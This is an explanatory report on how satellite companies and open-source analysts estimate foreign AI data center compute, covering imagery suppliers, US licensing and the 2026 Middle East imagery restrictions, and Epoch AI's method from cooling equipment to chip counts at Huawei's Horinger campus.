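# How satellite companies and open-source analysts track foreign AI data centers

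## What is foreign compute intelligence, and why can outsiders gather it?

Foreign compute intelligence is knowledge of how much AI computing power another country has, where it is, who controls it and how fast it is growing. "Compute" means the capacity of specialized chips to train and run AI models. Governments have an interest in the subject, but much of what the public knows comes from outsiders such as think tanks, research firms, journalists and independent researchers, who buy satellite images, read official notices and count machinery on roofs. Most of the published work comes from American and allied observers, and most of it concerns China.

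American policy explains a good part of the demand for foreign compute intelligence. The United States uses export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and nobody can judge how well those limits work without an estimate of how much compute China still has. The ChinaTalk newsletter piece *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* argues that the controls are only as good as the understanding of what the restricted chips enable.

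### AI data centers and the compute inside them

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The research institute Epoch AI publishes much of the open data on these sites. Its *Data centers* treats buildings as one site if they are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialized for AI.

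AI data centers produce more concentrated heat than older data centers because their chips have to sit close together to exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over 2 meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large machines outdoors. Much of what an observer can learn from above comes from this cooling equipment.

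Analysts measure the size of a site in two ways. The first is IT power, the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads, in megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the northern Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, had about 170 MW of IT power in August 2026. The second is computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5.

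Compute is a rough measure of what a country's AI developers can do because the best models need so much of it. The amount used to train a frontier model has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer short of chips has trouble keeping up. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article based on a tour of leading Chinese AI companies, concluded that compute shortages were holding them back. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that about 72% of all the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

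Still, a national compute total can mislead. Better software lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so last year's total is a weaker guide to what this year's models can do. H100e also captures only part of chip quality, because it measures peak arithmetic speed but not how fast chips pass data to each other. Nvidia's link between chips is more than ten times as fast as the standard connection on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei's own replacement for that connection has less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth and weaker support in common AI software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A hundred thousand H100e of Huawei chips is therefore probably less useful for training a large model than the same total in Nvidia chips.

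Rented capacity is the largest gap in a count of a country's data centers. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country without owning or importing any. Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) describes several cases, including a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.5 H100e each, those chips amount to 37,500 H100e, nearly half of what Epoch AI attributes to Horinger, and even a perfect survey of Chinese territory would miss them. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came close to the best American systems. According to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese report on the rising risks of renting compute in Southeast Asia, a White House official alleged that Moonshot had trained the model on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand and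 had also copied from an Anthropic model. If the allegation is right, counting data centers inside China would have been a poor guide to what Moonshot could build.

When Noah Tan wrote in May 2026, US law allowed Chinese firms to rent AI chips in overseas data centers. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping these rentals. By November 12, Chinese firms were hurrying to book capacity abroad before Washington acted, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Four days later, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) described the new US rule against the practice. It is not yet clear how much of the rented compute the rule will remove.

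### Why large sites are hard to hide

Outsiders can do this work because private satellite operators sell pictures of the Earth, known as commercial imagery. Cottier and Bye, for instance, bought pictures of Horinger that the American company Vantor took on August 18, 2026. Prices run from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a think-tank study by a trained imagery analyst. An institute can easily afford these prices, though they are high for a hobbyist.

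The detail in a satellite image depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 meters, the resolution of the free European Sentinel-2 images, an analyst can follow land clearing and see the outline of a building. At 30 centimeters, an analyst can count the fans on a cooling unit.

Several features together reveal a large AI site. The descriptions below draw on the Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

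| Sign | What it looks like from above | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | A large stretch of bare ground, then foundations | Every big building project begins this way |
| Main hall | The largest building on the site, often with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse has the same shape, but with trucks and loading bays along its edges |
| Cooling equipment | Rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the hall | Amazon's standard halls have no obvious outside fans |
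| Backup generators | Thin rectangular units in a row along the hall, without fans | Their total capacity sometimes falls well below the site's peak power |
| Substation | In the US, a gray open lot with transformers; in China, often a closed building with cables coming out | It may supply an unrelated neighbor |

No single feature proves that a building is a data center, but a hall with rows of generators, a substation and dozens of large fans is hard to explain as anything else, and it stays in view for years. At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and villages were demolished to make room. The first AI building was running by June 2025 and the third by August 2026. Concealing the project would have meant hiding it from every satellite pass for almost three years.

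Power lines can also reveal a data center. Scher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even public images show the transmission lines that feed aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of power. They think it unlikely that any large data center now runs on buried lines. But a state could put its chips inside an old smelter, so they propose that inspectors visit smelters.

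Information also gets out through workers, who talk, post photographs and change jobs. About 3,000 were on site at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Everlyn Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) cites a local report of nearly 30,000 workers across 22 data center projects in one high-tech zone near the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab. Epoch AI considers the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, a poor one, partly because so many people could reveal what they know.

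Often nobody is trying to hide these sites. Everlyn Tan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis toured the 800 MW campus they describe. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), published by the state-run People's Daily Online, includes a drone photograph of another data center in Ulanqab and a figure for the whole region's computing capacity. Analysts call findings from such material open-source intelligence (OSINT), a term that covers anything a person may lawfully obtain, including purchased images. When a local government announced that a fourth AI building at Horinger had passed a completion filing in September 2026, Epoch AI combined the notice with a satellite image and estimated that the building would start operating in December.

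Satellite images are valuable because owners exaggerate. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an investor who relied on the press release would have misjudged the schedule by months.

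All this applies to large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100e. A site of that size needs cooling towers or big chiller plants that look out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth that size can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The threshold is based on a single open study, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. It also holds only if nobody is deliberately hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with deliberate concealment, outsiders cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, a range that includes Horinger's size.

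Analysts can also recognize a data center in an image more easily than they can find one somewhere in a province. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that they can reliably pick out even very large sites without a hint about the location, because the buildings can look generic. Analysts usually get that hint from text. For example, Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched free images of the county for cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana.

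### What no image shows

An ordinary satellite picture doesn't show the inside of a data center, so it leaves out the most important facts: the type and number of chips, who owns them, who uses them, and for what.

The chip type alone can change the estimate of a site's computing power by a factor of two. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, while Nvidia H100 chips would give about 1,000 at the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use. The same halls with the same rooftop fans could therefore hold 81,000 or 170,000 H100e, and only outside knowledge of what Huawei makes and sells supports the lower number. Analysts also have to infer the number of chips, by estimating power from the cooling equipment and then chips from the power. The uncertainty is large, and Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger. Construction photos sometimes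 help a little, because bare foundations can show where the rows of racks will stand.

Outsiders can find even less evidence of who owns a data center and how it is used. Companies rent computing power from each other under secret contracts, and Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use. Vapor above a cooling tower shows that machines are running, but not whether they are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI.

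Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, but the Horinger campus suggests that they sometimes can. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, and one zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. Cottier and Bye concluded that the buildings in that zone were unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left them out of the total. This is a sensible inference, but nobody outside Huawei has published a check from inside the buildings.

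### Who is involved

Companies such as Vantor, Airbus and Planet Labs sell satellite images, some of them through resellers, and outside analysts use the images to make estimates. Many of these analysts learned how to do this on American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the first edition of its database, which covered 13 data centers, all in the United States, and 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* described the search. American local governments often publish building and air-quality permits, which analysts can use to check their estimates. Such documents can be much harder to get abroad, so analysts have less evidence for correcting their estimates of foreign sites.

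Intelligence agencies do related work in secret. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes imagery and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds satellites or buys access to them. Both also deal with the commercial sellers. Outsiders do not know how good the classified information on Chinese compute is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate, and offers its own in case the government does not.

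The last group is the watched state and its companies. In most of this work, these are the Chinese government, local authorities such as those around Horinger, and firms like Huawei. They know the true numbers, or at least their own share of them, and they can read what analysts publish in English.

An intelligence agency can brief its own government and nobody else, whereas a public report reaches citizens, officials and the rival at the same time. Cottier and Bye explained that they took colored "ghosts" on the cooling fans at Horinger as a sign that the fans were turning. With that explanation, skeptical readers can test the claim that the buildings are in use, and officials can cite it without a security clearance. But Huawei can also learn which part of the roof the analysts are looking at. Leaving the explanation out would have kept this from Huawei, but nobody else could have checked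 the analysts' number.

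## Who sells the images, and can a government cut them off?

An outside analyst can buy a satellite image without dealing with the company that owns the satellite. Resellers carry the catalogs of several operators and pass on requests for new images, known as tasking. Epoch AI mostly uses SkyWatch, a Canadian reseller, to buy existing images and to task satellites belonging to Vantor and Airbus. SkyFi in Texas and Apollo Mapping in Colorado offer similar services.

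Operators' satellites differ in how much detail they capture and how often they revisit a site. Most of the revisit rates below are the operators' own figures. Clouds reduce the number of usable images from every source except radar.

| Source | Finest detail | How often it can photograph a site | What it adds on data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor (US) and Airbus (France) | About 30 cm | Daily or more often, if a customer orders | Type and number of cooling units, fans on each unit |
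| BlackSky (US) | About 35 cm on its newest satellites | Several times a day | Much the same, with faster repeats |
| Planet (US) | About 3 m in its daily survey, 50 cm to order | Daily | Dates of land clearing, walls and roofs |
| ICEYE (Finland) and Capella (US), radar | About 25 cm | Daily or more often, at night and through cloud | Construction progress in cloudy regions |
| SatVu (UK), thermal | About 3.5 m | Depends on how many of its satellites are working | Whether a building is giving off heat |
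| Sentinel-2 (EU), free | 10 m | About every 5 days | Land clearing, building outlines |
| Landsat (US), free | 15 to 30 m | About every 8 days | Large clearings, with a record going back decades |
| Google Earth, free | Often below 1 m | Irregular, sometimes years apart | Finding and recognizing sites |

Vantor (Maxar Intelligence until 2025) and Airbus matter most for estimating compute, because analysts need their level of detail to count fans. Somewhat coarser images are enough to recognize a site. The Federation of American Scientists puts the threshold for recognizing most data center features at a resolution of 50 cm.

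Planet's strength is its coverage. Its fleet of more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Planet takes these pictures without waiting for requests, so an analyst who learns of a Chinese campus two years after work began can search the archive for the week it started. Sentinel-2 images provide the same kind of record for free, but they are less detailed and taken less often. The satellites with the sharpest images have patchier archives because they photograph narrower strips and mostly cover places that customers request.

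Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they can image a site that clouds hide for weeks. The investigative group Bellingcat mapped war damage across Iran and the Gulf by comparing free radar data from Europe's Sentinel-1 from before and after the damage, and an analyst can follow construction the same way. Radar images are much harder to read than photographs, though, and are poor for counting the fans on a chiller.

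Thermal images could help show whether a finished hall is running, which is hard to tell from ordinary pictures. SatVu's first thermal-imaging satellite failed in December 2023, about six months after launch. Epoch AI has sometimes used thermal video from drones to tell when a data center has started up, but a foreign analyst can hardly fly a drone over a Huawei campus. Some of the clearest pictures in Epoch AI's work on American sites come from Vexcel, which photographs from aircraft, but no such company can survey Inner Mongolia without Chinese permission. Analysts therefore depend more on satellites for Chinese sites than for American ones.

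Operators also compete on speed, which matters little for tracking data centers because they change over months. It would probably matter more to military users. Werner (2026), in *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes*, describes a sales event in January at which Vantor photographed the venue from orbit and delivered the 30 cm image 13 minutes later. Vantor chose the conditions for this demonstration.

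Some firms sell interpretation as well as images. SemiAnalysis, for instance, offers companies a model of the data center industry based partly on satellite images. Customers use it for forecasting and business intelligence, and the public cannot see it.

### What it costs to watch one campus

Satellite images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Large data centers cover tens to hundreds of football fields, and 200 American football fields are about one square kilometer. But sellers usually set a minimum order, often 25 square kilometers for archived images, so a buyer may have to pay for much more area than a single campus covers.

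On that assumption, an archived image costs $375 at the bottom of the range and $7,500 at $300 per square kilometer. A year of monthly images would cost between $4,500 and $90,000. The lower figure is probably closer for archived images, because CJR reports that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image. Images taken to order generally cost more, and an analyst may need them if the archive has nothing recent.

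Most analysts don't need a sharp image every month, because they can watch a site on free Sentinel-2 images and pay for a sharper one only when something has changed. Four archived images a year at $375 each cost $1,500. Even monthly images of 50 campuses would cost about $225,000 a year at that low price, which a well-funded institute could afford. Paying people to interpret the images may well cost more than the images themselves.

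### What American law allows

The greater risk to this work is that satellite companies stop selling images. Since 1992, every American company that operates an imaging satellite has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department. The licenses can give the government shutter control, the power to stop or delay the collection or sale of images. CJR notes that because such an order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, it is largely protected from challenge under the constitutional guarantee of press freedom.

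Shutter control is narrower than it sounds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), usually cited as 15 CFR Part 960, the Commerce Department sorts satellite systems into three tiers by asking who else sells similar data:

- **Tier 1:** sellers without an American license, such as foreign companies, already offer substantially the same data.
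- **Tier 2:** only other American licensees offer it.
- **Tier 3:** nobody else offers it.

The department can issue a "limited-operations directive", a temporary order to restrict collection or distribution, after the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State decides one is needed. Only holders of Tier 2 and Tier 3 licenses must obey these directives. As foreign satellites improve, American systems can move down to Tier 1, and the government loses this power over them.

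An American satellite that matches Airbus's 30 cm pictures would therefore have a good case for Tier 1. Planet's daily survey might not, because the comparison also includes how often a system returns to a place. The government accepted this loss of control for commercial reasons. In the Federal Register (2020), it said it wanted the United States to remain the "flag of choice" for companies that run imaging satellites.

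One of the two conditions that apply in every tier concerns Israel. A licensee may not distribute images of the country that are sharper than those the Commerce Department has found to be available from commercial sources. The rule dates from a 1996 law, and the limit was 2 meters until the department lowered it to 40 cm in 2020. At 2 meters, an analyst could have seen that an Israeli data center existed but could not have counted its cooling units, while 40 cm is sharp enough to recognize most of the equipment.

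The other condition requires licensees to offer any government, on request and on reasonable terms, the raw images they have collected of its territory, unless the law or the license forbids it. In principle, Beijing could use this condition to ask Vantor for its pictures of Horinger.

### How governments have restricted images in practice

According to CJR, the US government has never formally used shutter control. It has bought up images, cut off access to images it had already paid for, and asked companies to withhold images. Other governments have made their own arrangements.

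| When | Who restricted images | What became unavailable | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | The Pentagon, by buying all the capacity on offer | New high-resolution images of Afghanistan | About two months |
| From October 2023 | Planet and Maxar (now Vantor) | Some images of Gaza and its surroundings, or their prompt release | Unclear |
| From May 2024 | Unnamed satellite companies, by agreement with Ukraine | Some images of Ukrainian territory | Unclear |
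| March 2025 | The US government | Ukraine's access to images that Washington had bought | About a week |
| From March 2026 | Planet, at first after talks with officials and later at Washington's request | Images of Iran, the Gulf and neighboring areas | About four months for many images, with some limits lasting into the fall |
| From March 2026 | The European Union | Copernicus images of parts of the Middle East during their first 24 hours | Still in force in early November |

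The 2001 purchase worked because only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, puts the price at more than $1.9 million. Several companies in several countries now sell images that are as good or better. Buying up all their images of an area would cost far more, and the foreign sellers would have to agree.

Ukraine's case in 2025 was different because the US government cut off access to images it had bought itself. Ukrainian officials had been using a portal that Maxar ran for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). When President Trump paused intelligence support to Ukraine, their accounts stopped working. A think tank faces the same risk if it relies on a government's free access program, but not if it buys its own images.

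### The blackout during the war with Iran

The restrictions of 2026 came in steps and went further than any before them. American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on February 28. In the first days, news organizations used commercial images, many from Planet, to show damage to American bases and to investigate a strike on a school that killed 175 people.

On March 6, Planet announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. The company said both decisions came from discussions with experts inside and outside government, and that it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to target allied troops and civilians.

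Planet made the hold indefinite on April 4. It told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to voluntarily withhold images of a designated area. Planet removed images taken since about March 9 from its catalog but would still release some case by case. Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* reported that the company expected the policy to last until the conflict ended.

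The other companies' actions and motives are less clear. Shakil (2026), writing for Reuters, repeated Planet's statement that Washington had approached every provider. Vantor told CJR that it had received no explicit request and was following its own long-standing policy of tightening access during conflicts. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Washington approached Vantor so informally that the company did not count it as a request. BlackSky, ICEYE and Capella did not answer CJR's questions.

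By early July, Planet had reopened access to roughly 250,000 high-resolution images taken from March 9 onward, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). But restrictions continued. On October 6, Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* told customers that for six months there had been "no-go security zones" where it could not deliver high-resolution images, mostly in the Middle East but also in Europe and North America. It added that the zones had shrunk considerably in recent weeks. In November, the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in the New York Times that Planet had restored only part of its Middle East coverage, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

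The argument for some delay is serious. A recent image of a crowded airfield helps anyone who wants to bomb it, and delivery within minutes increases the danger. Militarnyi reports suspicions in the administration and Congress that Iran had used commercial images to choose targets. CJR reported in May that it had found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and noted that Iran had satellite images from other sources.

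An indefinite hold is harder to justify on these grounds. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week hold would solve the targeting problem. He guessed that the rest of the hold was due to embarrassment over what the early images had revealed. The Pentagon and the NRO declined to answer Ballinger and Toombs's questions.

Planet complied with a request that it could lawfully have refused. The US government is these companies' largest customer, and Ballinger argues that this gives its requests great weight. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50% in 2025, faster than any other part of the company. The tiers in the licensing rules limit the government's orders but not its requests to a supplier that wants its next contract. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National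 Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could make such requests even harder to refuse.

### What a blackout would do to data center monitoring

The area restricted in 2026 already included data centers. Planet's first hold covered the Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates, where the Federation of American Scientists had found that construction at Khazna's Ajman campus lagged behind the company's announcements. Anyone who wanted to repeat that check with new Planet images in the spring would have had to wait.

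A two-week wait would hardly have mattered, given that about 20 months passed at Horinger between the first land clearing and the start of the first AI building. A four-month blackout is more serious, because a hall could receive all its cooling equipment in that time and be added to the public count months late. But a data center, unlike a ship or a missile launcher, doesn't move, so the next available image will show it. Planet also kept taking pictures while it withheld them, so analysts could date what they had missed once it reopened the catalog.

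A formal directive could do more lasting damage, because it can stop a company from collecting images as well as selling them. Later images would still show the finished building, but analysts would never get a record of its construction, including any view of the bare foundations.

A cutoff would hurt analysts most if the data centers came under attack. People would want to know how much compute had survived, and the 2026 restrictions kept pictures of damage from the public. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. With no recent images on sale, outsiders would have to rely on either the attacker's or the owner's account of the damage.

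It is uncertain whether the US government would ask for a blackout over China in a crisis. American officials might welcome public evidence about Chinese data centers, and Inner Mongolia is far from any American base. But the areas restricted in 2026 did not closely match where American troops were. They also included Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Ballinger and Toombs. A zone drawn around a conflict in East Asia could easily include data centers unrelated to the fighting.

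### Whether European and Asian suppliers would fill the gap

Airbus is the obvious replacement supplier of images for counting fans. The American licensing rules cover satellites that operate from within the United States or that an American person or company controls, so they do not cover satellites that Airbus runs from France. During the blackout, New Lines Magazine bought high-resolution Airbus images for an investigation of Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, so at least some images stayed on sale.

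An Airbus spokesperson declined to discuss the company's policy for the region, telling CJR only that it complied with sanctions, export controls and other regulations. Apollo Mapping, which resells both Airbus and American images, did not specify in its notice about no-go zones which operators had set them. Airbus is probably the best backup for analysts of Chinese data centers, but relying on one company would leave them with few alternatives if its policy changed.

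Washington has some influence over the release of free European satellite images. Copernicus, the EU program that runs the Sentinel satellites, normally publishes its images within hours. According to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026), American officials asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, on May 26 to slow the release of images of the Gulf, and on July 13 the EU Council, which represents the member governments, approved a 24-hour delay.

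Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared it null and void. Then Bellingcat found that images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been appearing more than 24 hours late since March, well before the American request. Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reported that on November 5 the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm which areas they covered. A day's delay in a 10-meter image does no harm to a study of data centers, but it is worrying that users had to discover the restriction for themselves.

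The Trump administration has cut funding for the next mission of Landsat, the free American source of satellite images, and told NASA to study whether private companies could take over the work. Researchers warned CJR that a commercial Landsat could face the same pressure as Planet.

In Asia, South Korea's SI Imaging Services sells images with submeter detail, and reporters used Asian as well as European sources during the blackout. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped selling images of certain places, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered their own. That undermined the purpose of the restrictions on Middle East images. But Chinese sellers would be of little help to someone counting data centers in China, because they are subject to the Chinese government.

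Analysts might also use pictures that the watched state publishes. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post used 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media to document damage at 15 American military sites. The reporters checked 109 of the images against free Sentinel-2 images. CJR adds that older Planet pictures helped with the checking and revealed ten damaged structures missing from the Iranian set.

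The method would work only partly for data centers. Sentinel-2 images can confirm that a building in a Chinese press photograph exists and has the right shape, but they can't show how many fans are on its roof.

Governments have become more interested in owning satellites since the events of 2025 and 2026. Vantor saw more interest from foreign governments after Ukraine lost its access. In June 2026, European officials approved the requirements for an autonomous observation program to serve security needs, according to Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash*. Such satellites will help outside analysts only if their owners sell or publish the images. Common Space, a nonprofit co-founded by former Maxar project manager Bill Greer, wants to build a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups. It still has to raise the money and find a country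 outside American control to operate from.

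## How does an analyst get from a satellite image to a number of chips?

To get from the cooling equipment in a satellite image to a number of chips, an analyst estimates how much heat the units can remove, how much power the computers draw, and how much of that power goes to each chip. Epoch AI publishes its formulas for these steps and, for Huawei's campus at Horinger, the full calculation. Outsiders can therefore check its work, which they cannot do with the model that SemiAnalysis sells to companies.

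### Finding a site and dating it

The search usually starts with text. Epoch AI's researchers collect leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. Searching for one site sometimes leads them to others. While looking for a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they found new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. If a lead gives only a city or county and images of the area aren't enough to locate the site, they use AI tools to search for documents with a more exact address.

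The resulting list is far from complete. 404 Media reported that in November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the coverage less lopsided. A Chinese campus may still be missing from the list only because nobody has looked at it yet.

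Once they have a location, the researchers go back through older images to date each stage of construction. Free Sentinel-2 pictures show when crews cleared the land and when the roofs went on. Seeing the cooling equipment requires sharper pictures, and the record for Horinger includes seven of them. Each date in such a record is the date of a picture, so the event may have happened weeks earlier. Building 1 at Horinger looked structurally complete on February 24, 2025, and was running on June 11. It probably started running sometime in those 15 weeks, but outsiders can't tell exactly when.

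### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can do. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model estimates how much heat one unit can remove, given its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, need a different version of the model from cooling towers, which evaporate water. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

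IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers. This overhead is between 1 and the facility's peak PUE. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computers, and peak PUE is that ratio at full capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for all others.

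A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model's estimate of their total capacity is 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the towers can support about 191 MW of IT power, and with a peak PUE of 1.2 the whole facility would need about 230 MW. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. At the usual industry conversion of 3 gallons per minute per ton of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton, that equals 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

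This figure is for capacity, and the operator may use less of it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts can count cooling towers in an image but cannot determine how fast the fans turn. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

### From megawatts to chips

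Sometimes an owner has revealed how many chips a site holds. Epoch AI's entry for one American data center took its count of 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips partly from Elon Musk's posts, according to 404 Media. In such cases the analyst can work from the chips to the power:

IT power = chip quantity × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than a count of fans and uses it to test the cooling model.

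For most sites, though, nobody outside knows the chips. Epoch AI then infers the type from its own estimates of who bought which chips and when, on the assumption that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. A Microsoft site that started up by the second quarter of 2025, for instance, would get Nvidia's B200. The number of chips follows from the power:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

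The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that share a server with the AI chips. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI replaces the two overheads with a single factor of 1.74, which it takes from the specifications of an Nvidia system. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would then take up 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 MW would supply about 57,000 of them. The last formula converts the chips to a common unit:

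H100e = chip quantity × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed. Nvidia advertises twice that figure, but the higher figure applies only to calculations that can skip zeros, which most large training runs probably do not do.

Epoch AI's figures for the chips that xAI and Amazon own come partly from its estimates of their data centers, so using those figures to estimate the chips in the same data centers would be circular. Epoch AI says it relies only on the independent parts of its ownership data.

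### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Cottier and Bye applied these steps to Horinger in November 2026. They first decided which buildings held AI chips, leaving out the North zone because of its sparse cooling. One roof there had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and the roof next to it had no visible cooling. Roofs in the South zone had many more cooling towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so the North buildings are poor candidates. Those buildings also did not seem to be waiting for equipment, because their cooling units had not changed for at least six months.

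Sparse cooling does not always rule out AI chips. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of them with no obvious fans outside. But Huawei installed dense cooling on buildings of similar design elsewhere on the campus, and it would have had little reason to cool its AI chips in two different ways, so the sparsely cooled buildings probably do not hold them.

That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment that these buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. The evidence that the buildings hold AI servers came partly from Huawei's documents, which describe equipment designed for training and running large models.

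Epoch AI also based its next adjustment on a written source, which reported that operators had filled about 76% of the racks in the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. Epoch AI applied that rate to Huawei's buildings. Multiplying 286 MW by 0.76 gives about 217 MW, which differs from the published total of 216 MW only by rounding. Three of the four buildings, with a combined 170 MW, were running by August 2026.

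The table breaks Epoch AI's running totals down by building. The last two rows are forecasts.

| Building | Running by | IT power | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 | Finished exterior, moving fans; vapor in March 2026 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 | Finished exterior, moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 | Finished exterior, moving fans |
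| 2 (West) | December 2026 | 46 MW | 23,000 | Completion filing in September, plus three months to install servers |
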